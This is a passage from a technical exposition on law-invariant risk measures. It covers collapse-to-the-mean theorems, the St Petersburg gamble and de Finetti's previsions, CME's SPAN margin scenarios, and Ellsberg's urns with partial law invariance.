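ρ(X + tZ) = ρ(X) + tρ(Z) for every X and every t.

For a coherent measure, this follows from linearity along Z. Pooling X with tZ gives ρ(X + tZ) ≥ ρ(X) + tρ(Z). Pooling X + tZ with −tZ gives ρ(X) ≥ ρ(X + tZ) − tρ(Z), which rearranges to the reverse inequality.

The axiom for cash does not conflict with law invariance, because shuffling a constant payoff across the states leaves it unchanged. Shuffling Z produces new assets, and law invariance requires each of them to have the same property as Z. Let Z′ be Z with its payoffs in states i and j swapped. Z and Z′ have the same value, so adding t units of Z and subtracting t units of Z′ leaves the value of any position unchanged. But this trade only moves money from one of these states to the other, and we can choose the amount by choosing t.

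Other rearrangements of Z do the same for any other pair of states. We can therefore move money between states until X pays its mean in every state, without changing its value. Translation invariance for cash then gives ρ(X) = ρ(0) + E[X], where ρ(0) is zero under the usual convention. On a finite space this argument needs neither coherence nor monotonicity. Many cautious measures satisfy both cash invariance and law invariance, but if translation invariance also holds for a single risky asset, only the mean remains.

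Bellini and colleagues use the same idea on atomless spaces. If Z has a nonzero mean, combinations of its rearrangements can approximate every payoff, and a continuity condition extends linearity from these combinations to their limits.

### Capital held in a risky asset

The result affects capital requirements when a supervisor lets a firm hold its capital in an asset riskier than cash. The requirement is then the cost of the smallest holding of this "eligible asset" that makes the firm's position acceptable.

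Let the eligible asset be the share from the table, which costs 100 and pays 80 in a recession or 130 in a boom. Suppose a position is acceptable if it never loses money.

| Position | Capital if held in cash | Capital if held in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 40 in a recession | 40 | 50 |
| Loses 40 in a boom | 40 | 30.8 |

Covering the recession loss takes half a share, since half of 80 is 40, but covering the boom loss takes only 40/130 of a share. The requirements differ because the share is worth less in the recession than in the boom. The requirement therefore does not depend only on the law, even though the test of acceptability does.

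Changing the test does not get rid of the problem. If the eligible asset costs S₀ and has a risky payoff S₁, a law-invariant requirement that is convex and satisfies a continuity condition must be

κ(X) = κ(0) − (S₀/E[S₁]) E[X],

as Bellini and colleagues prove. With κ(0) = 0, both positions in the table would need capital of (100/105) × 20, or about 19. The firm that loses 40 in a recession would hold 0.19 shares. It would still be 24.8 short in a recession, and the formula would treat this as balanced by a surplus of 24.8 in a boom. If the requirement also has to be translation-invariant for cash, the eligible asset must have an expected return of zero, the same as cash.

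### More general versions

Later work removed most of the original assumptions. *Law invariant convex risk measures* (Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, 2005) dropped the requirement that the measure scale with the position. *Limitations of law-invariant insurance pricing* (Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues, 2018) dropped monotonicity and allowed unbounded payoffs, and the 2021 paper covered a wider class of payoff spaces. Liebrich and Munari relaxed the convexity assumption (concavity in the gains convention).

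All the measures below are law-invariant under an atomless P. They also satisfy a continuity condition like the Fatou property, which the assumptions in the first two rows guarantee.

| Result | Measures covered | Condition on a non-constant Z | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castagnoli and colleagues | coherent Choquet rules, bounded payoffs | no spread | expectation |
| Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin | concave monetary, bounded payoffs | linear at every size | expectation |
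| Bellini and colleagues, 2018 | concave | linear at every size, nonzero mean | multiple of the expectation |
| Bellini and colleagues, 2021 | concave, wider class of spaces | linear at every size, up to a constant | a·E[X] + b if Z has nonzero mean, otherwise some function of the mean |
| Liebrich and Munari | quasiconcave | translation-invariant from every sure amount, nonzero mean | a·E[X] + b |
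| Liebrich | averse to mean-preserving spreads | mean zero, and adding any amount of it to any sure payoff never lowers the value | some function of the mean |

The phrase "at every size" matters for measures that do not scale in proportion to the payoff. Consider ρ(X) = min{E[X], ess inf X + 1}, which is monetary, concave and law-invariant. A fair coin toss for 1 dollar is worth 0 on either side, so it has no spread, but a toss for 2 dollars is worth −1 on either side. Only small trades are frictionless, and the measure does not collapse to the mean. The 2018 paper by Bellini and colleagues makes the same point with a rule that gives a payoff of zero the price −1, whereas the measure here gives it the price 0.

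The mean of Z matters if cash can have a spread between its buying and selling prices. In another example from the 2018 paper, the selling price of a payoff is its mean if that is positive and zero otherwise. Every payoff with mean zero is then frictionless, but a sure dollar has a selling price of 1 and a buying price of 0. Translation invariance for cash excludes such a spread, and under that assumption the 2021 theorem gives a·E[X] + b whatever the mean of Z.

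The continuity condition is also necessary. Bellini and colleagues give an example of a functional that, in the gains convention, assigns 0 to payoffs with a discrete distribution and minus infinity to all others. It is concave, law-invariant and linear along every coin bet, but it is not a function of the mean.

A quasiconcave measure never values a mixture of two prospects below the less valuable of the two. For these measures, Liebrich and Munari show that the value has to be linear as the holding of Z grows from every sure amount, because linearity from one starting point is not enough.

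The collapse to the mean also occurs for some Choquet rules that are not concave, built by mixing a cautious rule with its optimistic mirror image, unless the mixture is exactly half and half. An example of this exception is the rule that values each prospect halfway between its worst and best payoffs. It is monotone, translation-invariant and law-invariant, and it gives every prospect the same buying and selling price. But it values a 1% chance of 100 at 50, while the mean is 1.

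Liebrich requires only that the measure never rank a mean-preserving spread above the original prospect. It need not be concave, monotone or translation invariant for cash. The condition on Z allows a different gamble for each sure amount. The proof uses the fact that a large enough stake in any mean-zero gamble is more spread out than any given prospect with finitely many values.

For example, let X pay 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 10. A coin toss that pays 1,000 or loses 980 also has mean 10, and it is a mean-preserving spread of X. If the measure does not mind adding coin tosses of any size to a sure 10, then

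ρ(10) ≥ ρ(X) ≥ ρ(10 ± 990) ≥ ρ(10),

where 10 ± 990 denotes the toss. All the values are equal, so X is worth the same as a sure 10. The continuity condition extends this to prospects with infinitely many possible values. Liebrich proves a version for preferences too, including incomplete ones that leave some pairs of prospects unranked.

### What a modeller can do

One solution is to give up law invariance for traded risks. The price of a recession asset then comes from the market, while an actuary still prices fires and deaths from their odds. This is called partial law invariance. Bellini and colleagues note that recent work on market-consistent insurance valuation takes this approach, and that Bühlmann had already proposed premium rules without full law invariance in 1980. The modeller needs to know how each payoff depends on the state of the economy, as well as the market prices for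 those states. A record of past payoffs doesn't contain this information, but the modeller can draw on economists' records of recessions and prices published by exchanges.

The alternative is to keep law invariance and accept trading frictions. Under a coherent law-invariant rule, either every risky payoff has a positive spread or none does. For the share in the table, the spread must be at least 5% of the market price, much more than investors pay to trade the shares of large companies. The rule's selling price is never below the payoff's mean, which is 105 here, and its buying price must be at most 100 to avoid exceeding the market price. A spread this large is easier to accept for fire insurance, since a householder who buys a policy has no market in which to sell the same cover at the same price.

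## The St Petersburg gamble and its copies

Liebrich reviews the results on the collapse to the mean, which concern prospects with a finite mean. When the mean is infinite, additivity and law invariance can contradict each other.

The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble S. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. S pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each payoff 2ⁿ has probability 1/2ⁿ and so adds 1 to the mean, which is therefore infinite.

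Now toss a separate fair coin and define two more prospects:

| | Separate coin lands heads | Separate coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2S |
| Y | 2S | 2 |
| X + Y | 2 + 2S | 2 + 2S |

X pays 2 with probability 1/2. It pays 4 if the separate coin lands tails and S pays 2, which has probability 1/4. It pays 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. So X has the same law as S, and so does Y.

Suppose a rule gives S a finite value v and is additive, translation-invariant and law-invariant. Then X and Y are each worth v, and 2 + 2S is worth 2 + 2v. Since X + Y = 2 + 2S in every state, 2v = 2 + 2v, which is impossible.

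If we give up law invariance, the same equation gives ρ(X) + ρ(Y) = 2ρ(S) + 2, so at least one of X and Y is worth at least 1 more than S, although all three have the same distribution. We can then build two new copies from whichever of X and Y is worth more, using another fair coin. At least one of these is worth at least 2 more than S, and after k rounds some copy is worth at least k more.

Such rules exist. Someone who thinks that the coin in the St Petersburg game lands heads 75% of the time, and that the other coins are fair, values S at 3, X and Y at 4, and the next copies at 5. These values differ because of an ordinary disagreement about whether one coin is fair. Someone who accepts that all the coins are fair has a harder problem, because no finite value for S is high enough if they value bounded prospects at their means. Let Sₙ pay the same as S if heads comes within n tosses, and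 nothing otherwise. Its mean is n, so by monotonicity S is worth at least n for every n.

### Indifference and sure loss

Bruno de Finetti's theory of probability starts from "previsions", which are prices at which a person is willing to both buy and sell a prospect in any quantity. Previsions are coherent if no finite set of these trades loses more than some fixed positive amount in every state. This differs from the coherence of risk measures. For bounded prospects, coherent previsions are expectations, so they are additive.

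Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2006) extended the theory to unbounded prospects in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, published in final form in 2009 as *Preference for equivalent random variables*. Their theorem covers prospects, such as S, whose prevision must be infinite. Coherent preferences cannot be indifferent among all such prospects with the same law, because the difference between some two of them must have a positive prevision.

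S has no finite price, but a swap of S for either of its copies, X or Y, can have one. The two swaps together gain (X − S) + (Y − S) = 2 in every state, so coherence requires their prices to add up to 2. It doesn't fix the individual prices, which could be 1 and 1, or 5 and −3.

Suppose a person holds X and Y and is indifferent between X, Y and S. A dealer offers to pay them 0.50 to swap X for S, and the same to swap Y for S. The person accepts both offers and ends up with 2S + 1 instead of 2S + 2, a loss of 1 in every state. Breaking law invariance with the halved coin rule lost money only on average, but keeping it here leads to a certain loss, at least for someone who judges each swap separately. Someone who considers the whole holding and prefers more money to less will refuse at least one of the swaps.

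The extra value of X therefore comes from additivity and need not involve a mistake about the odds, a hidden belief or a greater need for money on one side of the coin. It is defensible only to the extent that additivity is a reasonable requirement for gambles of this kind.

### A gamble with a finite mean

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009), in *Some results about unbounded expected utilities*, pair the St Petersburg construction with one that uses a gamble with a finite mean. Let G pay n if the first head comes on toss n, so its mean is 2. With the separate coin, let U pay G + 1 on heads and 1 on tails, and let V pay 1 on heads and G + 1 on tails. G, U and V have the same law, and U + V − G = 2 in every state.

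If the three have the same finite value w, then 2w − w = 2, so w = 2. This time there is no contradiction, but law invariance allows only the mean. De Finetti's coherence also allows other previsions, such as 4 for U, 8 for V and 10 for G, since 4 + 8 − 10 = 2. The paper calls the excess over the mean a "boost".

A buyer who pays 10 for G is not certain to lose, because G has no upper limit and no finite set of bounded bets can cancel its largest payoffs. The price still looks absurd, since G pays more than 10 with probability 1/1,024 and the buyer loses 8 on average. Prices below 2 are incoherent, because cutting G off after n tosses gives a bounded prospect that never pays more than G, and the means of these prospects approach 2 as n grows.

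Continuity from below requires the values of the cut-off versions to converge to the value of the whole prospect, which rules out boosts. Schervish and colleagues conclude that without this condition, the value of an unbounded prospect is not a function of its law alone. There is a good case for imposing the condition on G, since a boost of 8 does not come from any payoff that G can make. However late we cut G off, the cut-off version is worth less than 2. But continuity does not settle the St Petersburg case, where the two swaps must still be worth 2 in total.

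On some spaces, a boost can be law-invariant. Chen and colleagues constructed a counterexample using a prospect that pays n! (the product 1 × 2 × … × n) with probability just under 1/(2ⁿ(n + 1)!), for each n from 3 upwards. The prospect's mean is less than 1/8. An additive, monotone and law-invariant rule on their space values this prospect above its mean and gives every copy the same boost. This rule must still value G at 2.

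### Replies and later work

Nobody can pay unlimited prizes, so suppose the casino pays at most 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The capped versions of S, X and Y still share a law, and each has a mean of 31. Their values no longer conflict, because X + Y no longer always equals 2 + 2S. When S reaches the cap, X + Y falls short of 2 + 2S by 2³⁰. This happens with probability 2⁻²⁹, or about 1 in 537 million, so the average shortfall is exactly 2. A higher cap makes the shortfall larger and rarer, but its average stays at 2. With no cap there is no shortfall, and the discrepancy of 2 must appear in the values instead.

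The reply works for real casinos, but it is less help to a theory of preference meant to cover unbounded utility, which by assumption has no cap.

Another reply questions whether a person must be indifferent between prospects with the same law. Classical expected-utility theories, including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, treat people as indifferent between such prospects. Schervish and colleagues point out that in these theories preference is a relation between lotteries, which specify only the odds of each outcome. Such a theory cannot express a preference for X over S. The online post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* proves its theorems for preferences over all probability distributions, but its author finds it plausible to reject that premise and suggests that people with unbounded utilities should.

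Ordinary integrals cannot represent boosts, so the 2009 work used a more general one, the Daniell integral, which starts with values for simple prospects and uses them to bound the values of others. This integral handled G but did not settle how to treat infinite previsions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, interpret an infinite prevision as a one-sided offer, in which the person will buy S at any finite price but won't sell it at any finite price. They show that infinity is the only coherent prevision for S once the probabilities of the tosses are fixed. If one prospect has prevision ∞ and another −∞, the prevision of their sum can't be found by adding the two, and in their example any value for it is coherent.

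### How the standard measures escape

The five standard measures are law-invariant, so none can be both finite-valued and additive. The table also includes the position of the casino, which owes the payoffs.

| | S, X or Y alone | X + Y | Owing S, X or Y alone | Owing X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | ∞ | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Essential infimum | 2 | 6 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Essential supremum | ∞ | ∞ | −2 | −6 |
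| VaR, 5% | 2 | 6 | −32 | −66 |
| CVaR, 5% | 2 | 6 | −∞ | −∞ |

The expectation satisfies the equation only in the sense that ∞ = 2 + ∞. It also gives S and S + 1,000 the same value, and it is undefined for the swap X − S.

VaR, CVaR and the essential infimum assign S a value of 2, because half of its probability is on the lowest payoff. They assign X + Y a value of 6, rather than the 4 that additivity would require, because X and Y are never both at their minimum. Even when S pays 2, one of them pays 4. X + Y has a different law from 2S, so a law-invariant measure can reflect the hedge, and giving up additivity seems a minor loss in this case.

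For the casino, only VaR and the essential supremum are finite, and both penalise pooling. Under VaR, each debt is worth −32 and the two together are worth −66, which is 2 worse than the sum of the separate values.

### Why cautious measures need a finite mean

A law-invariant concave monetary measure cannot give the casino's debt, −S, a finite value. Let w be the value of −S. By law invariance, −X and −Y also have value w. Their average is −S − 1, which has value w − 1. Under a concave measure, the average of two positions with value w has value at least w, so w − 1 ≥ w. No finite w satisfies this, so w = −∞.

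Delbaen (2009), in *Risk Measures for Non-Integrable Random Variables*, proves a more general result that does not assume the risk measure is law-invariant. It assumes instead that if the collection of prospects contains a prospect, it also contains every prospect with the same law and every prospect that is never larger in absolute size. If a risk measure is finite on all of such a collection, every prospect in it has a finite mean. A measure that covers prospects with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, must therefore take infinite values somewhere.

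So giving up law invariance does not make every value finite. The person who distrusts the St Petersburg coin values S at 3, but assigns an infinite value to a second St Petersburg game played with a coin they accept as fair.

An earlier theorem covers the collection of all prospects on an atomless space. As Delbaen, in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, shows, no coherent measure is finite on all of them. The proof has three steps:

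1. If there were such a measure, there would also be a linear, monotone rule that never gives a lower value and that values a sure 1 at 1.
2. A linear, monotone rule on this space is continuous. If the probability that a prospect pays anything shrinks to zero, so does its value, however large the payoff.
3. Split the states into N equally likely groups. A sure 1 is the average of N prospects, each of which pays N on one group and nothing elsewhere. For large N, every one of these prospects has a value close to zero, and so their average cannot be worth 1.

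VaR is finite for every prospect and has all the other properties of a coherent measure, so Delbaen concludes that it must penalise pooling in some cases, as it does with the casino's debts. Delbaen's remedy allows a value of −∞ for positions that no amount of cash can make acceptable, but not +∞, which would let a firm withdraw unlimited capital.

With losses this heavy, it is not clear that a measure should reward pooling. If two casinos each owe an independent St Petersburg payoff, each has a VaR of −32, but if they agree to split the total equally, each has a VaR of −33. *Some remarks on the effect of risk sharing and diversification* examines this effect for distributions more skewed than the Cauchy and relates it to catastrophes with a positive probability of an infinite loss. Sharing such a loss only exposes more people to it, because half of an infinite loss is still infinite.

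### The natural domain

The natural domain for concave law-invariant measures is the set of prospects with a finite mean. Filipović and Svindland (2007), in *Convex Risk Measures Beyond Bounded Risks*, prove that these measures extend uniquely from bounded prospects to this domain, under the same conditions as for the Orlicz spaces mentioned earlier. Svindland (2010) notes that the larger domain includes normally distributed payoffs, which a theory of bounded prospects excludes.

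Without law invariance, the values of bounded prospects need not determine the value of an unbounded one, as with de Finetti's boosts. Filipović and Svindland construct a coherent measure that values every bounded prospect at its worst payoff but accepts some unbounded prospects that can lose money. With a suitable choice of prospect, their construction values G at 2 or more, although G's worst payoff is 1.

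The extension may also lose some continuity. *Maximum Lebesgue Extension of Monotone Convex Functions* (Owari, 2013) distinguishes the Fatou property, which survives, from a stronger condition that rules out jumps in either direction. The stronger condition lets an analyst approximate an unbounded prospect by cutting off its extreme payoffs, but it may fail on the larger domain even when it holds for bounded prospects.

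A risk measure can also be infinite for a prospect with a finite mean. According to *Coherent risk measures and uniform integrability* (2024), a coherent law-invariant measure is finite for every prospect with a finite mean exactly when there is a constant c such that the measured risk of every pure loss is at most c times its expected loss. For CVaR at 5%, c is 20. Insurance prices with a concave distortion function g meet this condition only if the slope of g is bounded, which excludes g(s) = √s.

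A loss that exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) for every x above 1 has a mean of 3. Its value is about −22 under CVaR at 5% and −∞ under the square-root distortion.

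## Worst cases over listed scenarios or rival models

A futures exchange requires each trader to keep a deposit, called margin, to cover plausible short-term losses on the trader's positions. In 1988, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) developed a system called SPAN to calculate margin, and CME Group's *span methodology* reports that more than 50 exchanges and clearing organisations use it. CME Group's *CME SPAN Methodology Overview* describes the margin as the worst loss a portfolio might reasonably incur, usually over one trading day.

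SPAN finds that loss from a list of scenarios rather than a probability distribution. CME Group's *Risk Arrays* describes sixteen scenarios for the futures price and volatility. In fourteen of them, the price stays the same or moves up or down by one third, two thirds or all of a preset range, while volatility rises or falls. The other two are extreme price moves well outside the range, and SPAN counts only about a third of the loss in these. SPAN adds up the portfolio's gains and losses in each scenario and takes the largest total loss.

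Artzner and colleagues examined SPAN in their 1999 paper, along with the margin rules of US securities regulators and quantile-based methods. SPAN's scenario calculation fits their definition of coherence. Each of the fourteen ordinary scenarios corresponds to a probability measure that makes that scenario certain. For the two extreme scenarios, counting a third of the loss is equivalent to assigning a probability of 1/3 to the extreme move and 2/3 to no move. The margin is therefore the largest expected loss under sixteen probability measures, which has the form of the dual representation.

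### Four moves out of ten

Suppose a price can make ten equally likely moves and the exchange lists only moves 1 to 4. The value of a position is its worst payoff on the list,

ρ(X) = min{X(1), X(2), X(3), X(4)},

and the capital it needs is −ρ(X), or nothing if ρ(X) is positive. Raising payoffs cannot lower this minimum, and adding c to every payoff raises it by c, so ρ is monetary. As a minimum of expectations it is also coherent.

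The measure is not law-invariant. A position that loses 100 in move 2 needs 100 of capital, while one that loses 100 in move 7 needs none, even though both lose 100 with probability 10% and otherwise pay 0.

A trader who knows the list can exploit this by selling insurance against moves that are not on it. Suppose each contract costs the buyer 5 and pays 100 if one particular move occurs, and the seller loses 5 on average.

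| Position | Payoff in moves 1–4 | Payoff in moves 5–10 | Mean | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells insurance on move 7 | 5 | −95 in move 7, otherwise 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Sells insurance on each of moves 5 to 10 | 30 | −70 | −30 | 30 |

The second trader loses 70 with probability 60% and needs no capital. If the trader sells a thousand times as much, the loss rises to 70,000 and the rule's value rises to 30,000, which the trader can use to support other positions.

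An exchange that leaves out move 7 is simplifying. It would be odd to explain the rule by a hidden belief, since the exchange does not think the move impossible, and money does not matter less to anyone when it occurs. The omission does little harm for ordinary futures, because their losses grow steadily with the size of the price move and will show up somewhere on the list. It causes trouble for positions whose losses occur between the listed moves.

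Selling options can produce such positions. The seller collects a premium and has to pay if the price passes some threshold. If the threshold is far from the current price, the option may show almost no loss in any of the sixteen scenarios and still cause a large loss later, as CME Group's *SPAN Generates 16 Risk Scenarios, Shocking Price and Volatility, to Determine Margins* explains. SPAN therefore sets a minimum charge for short options, which applies whenever the scenario loss is smaller.

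Suppose someone sells such an option and holds other contracts that exactly cancel it. The total payoff is constant, but under the rule as CME states it, the minimum charge still applies. Two portfolios with the same payoff in every state can therefore need different margins, so the margin with this floor is not a function of the payoff, and hence not of its law.

Adding every rearrangement to the toy rule's list makes the rule law-invariant. It then takes the worst payoff over all ten moves, and both of the original positions need 100. But a real price has no largest possible move, so the exchange would have to cut off the tail somewhere, and for that it needs probabilities. For example, CVaR at a tail fraction of 20% requires 50 for either position. The exchange must then defend its estimate that each move has a 10% chance, which the original rule did not need.

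Law invariance alone does not stop the trader either. VaR is law-invariant, yet it misses any loss that is rare enough, rather than losses in particular moves as the list does.

### How far SPAN 2 has moved

CME's successor system combines both methods. According to CME Group's *SPAN 2 Methodology and Functionality*, the margin is

x × historical risk + (1 − x) × stress risk + liquidity charge + concentration charge.

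The historical part is a VaR based on at least ten years of data, which CME rescales for volatility and correlation. The stress part covers past crises and hypothetical scenarios, and it leaves room for risk managers' judgment. So a position's margin still depends on which scenarios it loses money in. A trader can exploit the gaps in this formula only with losses that are both rare in the data and absent from the stress scenarios.

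The last two charges depend on how easily CME could sell the position. The concentration charge applies only above a certain size, so doubling a large position can more than double its margin. The formula as a whole is therefore not coherent, because a coherent measure must exactly double when the position doubles.

CME has also not moved all of its products yet. CME Group's *Explore Risk Management* dates the switch to 2023 for energy and 2024 for equities. Suzanne Sprague, CME's head of clearing, told FOW (2025) that interest rate and currency products would follow in 2026, with agriculture and metals last. Products still on the old system can receive offsets against some that have moved, and CME Group (2025) extended the list of eligible products.

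Hypothetical scenarios still matter in the new system. In August 2026, CME Group (2026) announced milder stress scenarios for some groups of equity products and a new volatility floor in the historical part. It expected most portfolio margins to change by less than 10%. Clancy (2026), in *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models*, reports that the banks that clear trades say the new VaR-based margins avoid some sudden jumps, but complain that they are less predictable and tend to be too low. Predictability is an advantage of a fixed list of scenarios, since anyone who has the list can compute the margin in advance.

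### Ellsberg's two urns

SPAN's list uses no probabilities. More often, a decision maker trusts some probabilities and doubts others. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. In a numerical version, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls. A second urn holds the same two colours, but we know only that its share of red, q, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. An analyst with no reason to favour either colour takes 0.5 as the reference probability.

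A cautious person might value each bet at its lowest mean over all the possible values of q:

| Bet | Mean if q = 0.3 | Mean if q = 0.5 | Mean if q = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on red, known urn | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 on red, unknown urn | 30 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 on black, unknown urn | 70 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 on red, known urn | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

This worst-case expectation is coherent but not law-invariant under the reference probability, since the first three bets have the same law but only one of them is worth 50. It also ranks 70 on the known urn above 100 on the unknown urn, although the bet of 100 stochastically dominates the bet of 70 under the reference probability. Monotonicity doesn't rank these two bets, because the known urn may produce a red ball when the unknown urn produces a black one.

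A person's preferences are probabilistically sophisticated if they are law invariant under some probability measure, which need not be fixed in advance. Shen and colleagues trace this condition to Machina and Schmeidler (1992). The halved coin rule satisfies it with a 3/4 chance of heads, and the pricing rule for recession and boom assets satisfies it with the risk-neutral probability.

No probability does the same for Ellsberg's urns. Suppose P′ did. The person would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, with 100 as the prize in both cases, and prefers a better chance of winning, so red must be more likely in the known urn under P′. The person also prefers the known urn when betting on black, so black must be more likely there too. But the chances of red and black sum to one in each urn, so they can't both be higher in the known one. A different opinion about the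 contents of the unknown urn therefore cannot explain the preferences.

### Is the choice a mistake?

People who prefer the known urn often keep that preference after hearing the argument. They can say that one probability of 0.5 comes from counting balls and the other from having no information, and that not knowing which colour is more common is not evidence that they are equally common. Whoever offers the bet on red may also have filled the urn, and would then have had a reason to put in fewer red balls.

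Repeating the bet does not remove this doubt, although it would for a fair coin. Over 1,000 draws with replacement, a 70 bet on the known urn pays about 35,000 in total, with a standard deviation of about 1,100. A 100 bet on the unknown urn pays about 30,000 if q is 0.3 and about 70,000 if q is 0.7. More draws bring the average payoff per draw closer to 30 in the first case and to 70 in the second, so the gap between the two cases remains. However, someone who watches the draws can soon estimate q and change bets.

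This caution can be expensive. Taking 70 on the known urn instead of 100 on the unknown one gains 5 per draw on average if q is 0.3, but loses 15 if q is 0.5 and 35 if q is 0.7. It helps only if q is below 0.35. Preferring the known urn at equal stakes is much easier to defend than giving up 30% of the prize for it.

The statistician Howard Raiffa raised a sharper objection, also in 1961. If the person may bet on either colour, they can toss a fair coin to choose it. The chance of winning 100 on the unknown urn is then ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is, and the worst-case value rises from 30 to 50. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and can choose the colour therefore has no reason to accept 35. The objection fails if the only bet on offer is on red. After the toss, however, the person holds an ordinary bet on one colour, worth 30, and would swap it for a bet that pays 70 on the known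 urn.

Milder rules can represent the preference for known odds without such a large sacrifice. Two of them are among the decision models that Shen and colleagues discuss. The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji transforms the mean under each possible q so that low means get extra weight, then averages the results. If the person thinks q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 and the transformation is a square root, the value of 100 on red from the unknown urn is ((√30 + √70)/2)² ≈ 47.9. The variational model of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini adds a penalty to the mean under each q, with larger penalties for less plausible values, and takes the lowest total. With a penalty of 250(q − 0.5)², the lowest total is 30 + 10 = 40, at q = 0.3.

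| Rule | 100 on red, known urn | 100 on red, unknown urn | Takes 70 on the known urn instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation at q = 0.5 | 50 | 50 | no |
| Smooth model | 50 | 47.9 | no |
| Variational model | 50 | 40 | no |
| Worst case | 50 | 30 | yes |

An experimenter can tell these rules apart by asking people which known chance of winning is exactly as good as a bet on the unknown urn. This chance is the bet's "matching probability". Under the worst-case rule, it is 0.3 for red and 0.3 for black. These sum to 0.6, and the shortfall of 0.4 from one measures the aversion to unknown odds. Shen and colleagues note that the method assumes that all events with the same known probability are equally good to bet on, so even research on departures from law invariance relies on law invariance for known probabilities.

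### Law invariance where the odds are trusted

Shen and colleagues turn that assumption into an axiom. They start with a collection 𝒢 of events whose probabilities are trustworthy. A measure is partially law-invariant if it gives the same value to any two prospects that depend only on events in 𝒢 and have the same law under P. The axiom puts no direct condition on other prospects. If 𝒢 contains every event, the axiom becomes ordinary law invariance.

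For the urns, 𝒢 contains the results of draws from the known urn. Their practical example is a firm that insures property and also holds a stock with a short price history. Years of claims data support the distribution of the insurance losses, while the distribution of the stock's losses is mostly guesswork. The firm has good reason to treat two insurance positions alike if they have the same law, but no good reason to do the same for an insurance position and a stock position whose laws match under a doubtful model.

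For monotone preferences, partial law invariance is equivalent to respecting stochastic dominance among prospects that depend only on 𝒢. The worst-case rule for the urns satisfies this condition because it never ranks 70 above 100 when both bets are on the known urn. It ranks the dominated bet higher only when the unknown urn is involved.

Their representation theorem covers coherent risk measures with the Fatou property, each of which is the lowest expected payoff over a set 𝒬 of probability measures. Full law invariance requires that shuffling equally likely events leave 𝒬 unchanged. Partial law invariance concerns only the probabilities that each Q in 𝒬 gives to the trusted events, those in 𝒢. Shuffling equally likely trusted events must leave the collection of these restricted measures unchanged, at least once its limits are included. The probability measures can vary freely on other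 events.

In the urn example every Q gives the known urn a 50% chance of red, so there is only one set of trusted probabilities, and shuffling has no effect on it. If some Q gave the known urn a 60% chance of red, the collection would also have to contain, at least as a limit, one that gave it 40%. (The theorem assumes that 𝒢 is atomless, which adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the known urn achieves.)

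The theorem also gives a recipe. Start with any coherent law-invariant measure for the trusted prospects, and extend each of its probability measures to the remaining events in whatever ways seem plausible. One of the measures that Shen and colleagues propose uses every Q that agrees with P on 𝒢 and makes no event more than 1/p times as likely as under P. It has three useful properties:

- A prospect that depends only on 𝒢 is worth its mean.
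- A prospect that is independent of 𝒢 is worth its CVaR at tail fraction p.
- Any other prospect is worth something between its CVaR and its mean.

Setting p = 5/7 reproduces the urns. No event can then be more than 1.4 times as likely as under P, so the chance of black from the unknown urn is at most 0.7 and the chance of red is at least 0.3. Under this measure, a bet that pays 100 on red is worth 50 with the known urn and 30 with the unknown urn. A bet that pays 100 if both urns produce red is worth 15, while its mean under P is 25 and its CVaR is 0.

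The new measure differs from the earlier worst-case rule on a bet that pays 100 if the two draws have the same colour. If q is fixed, the known urn works like Raiffa's coin and the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever q is, so the earlier rule gives 50. The new measure gives 30, because its set includes a Q under which the second urn is 30% red whenever the first draw is red and 70% red whenever it is black. This would be appropriate if an opponent filled the second urn after seeing the first draw, but it seems too cautious if somebody filled the urn beforehand.

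### Trust as a reason not to diversify

A bank can replace the expectation in this construction with CVaR and take the lowest CVaR over the measures that agree with P on 𝒢. This leaves the CVaR of trusted positions unchanged. Shen and colleagues show that the optimisation formula for CVaR still holds under suitable conditions on the set of measures. The only change is that the expected shortfall below z, given the trusted information, becomes the worst such shortfall over the set.

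They apply this to a portfolio of two assets with normally distributed returns. Both assets have a mean return of zero and a standard deviation of 10%, their correlation is 0.5, and the tail fraction is 5%. The investor trusts only the first asset's distribution. With full confidence in the model, the safest portfolio is an equal split. As doubt grows, the safest portfolio moves steadily towards the first asset until it contains nothing else. The shift is weaker if the second asset has a mean return of 5% or 10%. If the second asset's volatility is very low, the investor puts everything into that asset despite strong doubts.

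A law-invariant measure cannot produce this shift, because under P the two assets are interchangeable when their means and volatilities are equal. The shift reduces diversification, so if the model was right, the investor has taken on more risk than necessary.

An analyst may also trust the estimated law of each asset but not the estimate of how the assets move together. Shen and colleagues address this by requiring law invariance separately for each asset. Take the two bonds from earlier, each of which loses 100 with probability 4%, and suppose their defaults could be anything from independent to simultaneous. Each bond alone has a CVaR of −80 at a tail fraction of 5%. A portfolio of one of each has a CVaR of −103.2 if defaults are independent and −160 if they always coincide. The worst case is −160, the same as for two units of one bond, so diversifying does not reduce the measured risk.

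All of this depends on which events the analyst includes in 𝒢, and the theory doesn't help with that choice. In 2008 many firms would probably have counted mortgage defaults among the events whose probabilities they trusted.

### Law invariance under several probabilities at once

In 2021, Wang and Ziegel proposed a different weakening of law invariance, in which the analyst chooses a collection of rival probability measures rather than trusted events. Two prospects must have the same value if they have the same law under every measure in the collection. This is ordinary law invariance if the collection contains only P, and each added measure weakens the requirement.

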